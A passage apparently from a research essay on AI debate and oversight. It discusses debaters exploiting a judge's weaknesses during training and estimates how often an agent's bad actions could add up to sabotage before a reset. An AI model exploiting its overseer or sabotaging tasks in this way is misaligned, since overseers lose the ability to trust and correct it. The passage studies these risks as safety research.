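Continued training also gives debaters more time to find the judge's weaknesses. The stable accuracy in the DeepMind study is encouraging, but the study did not simulate a deployed model that keeps receiving new kinds of tasks.

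Whether the stakes are low depends on how many errors the agent makes and how many it needs to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset, and sabotage requires at least 30 bad ones. If errors are independent and 1% of actions are bad, the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million. If 3% are bad, the chance is about even. Buhl and colleagues count any incorrect answer as an error, whether the model is dishonest or mistaken. By that standard, Alice's error rate at her peak was still about 25%, though the problems were difficult and chosen to leave room for improvement.
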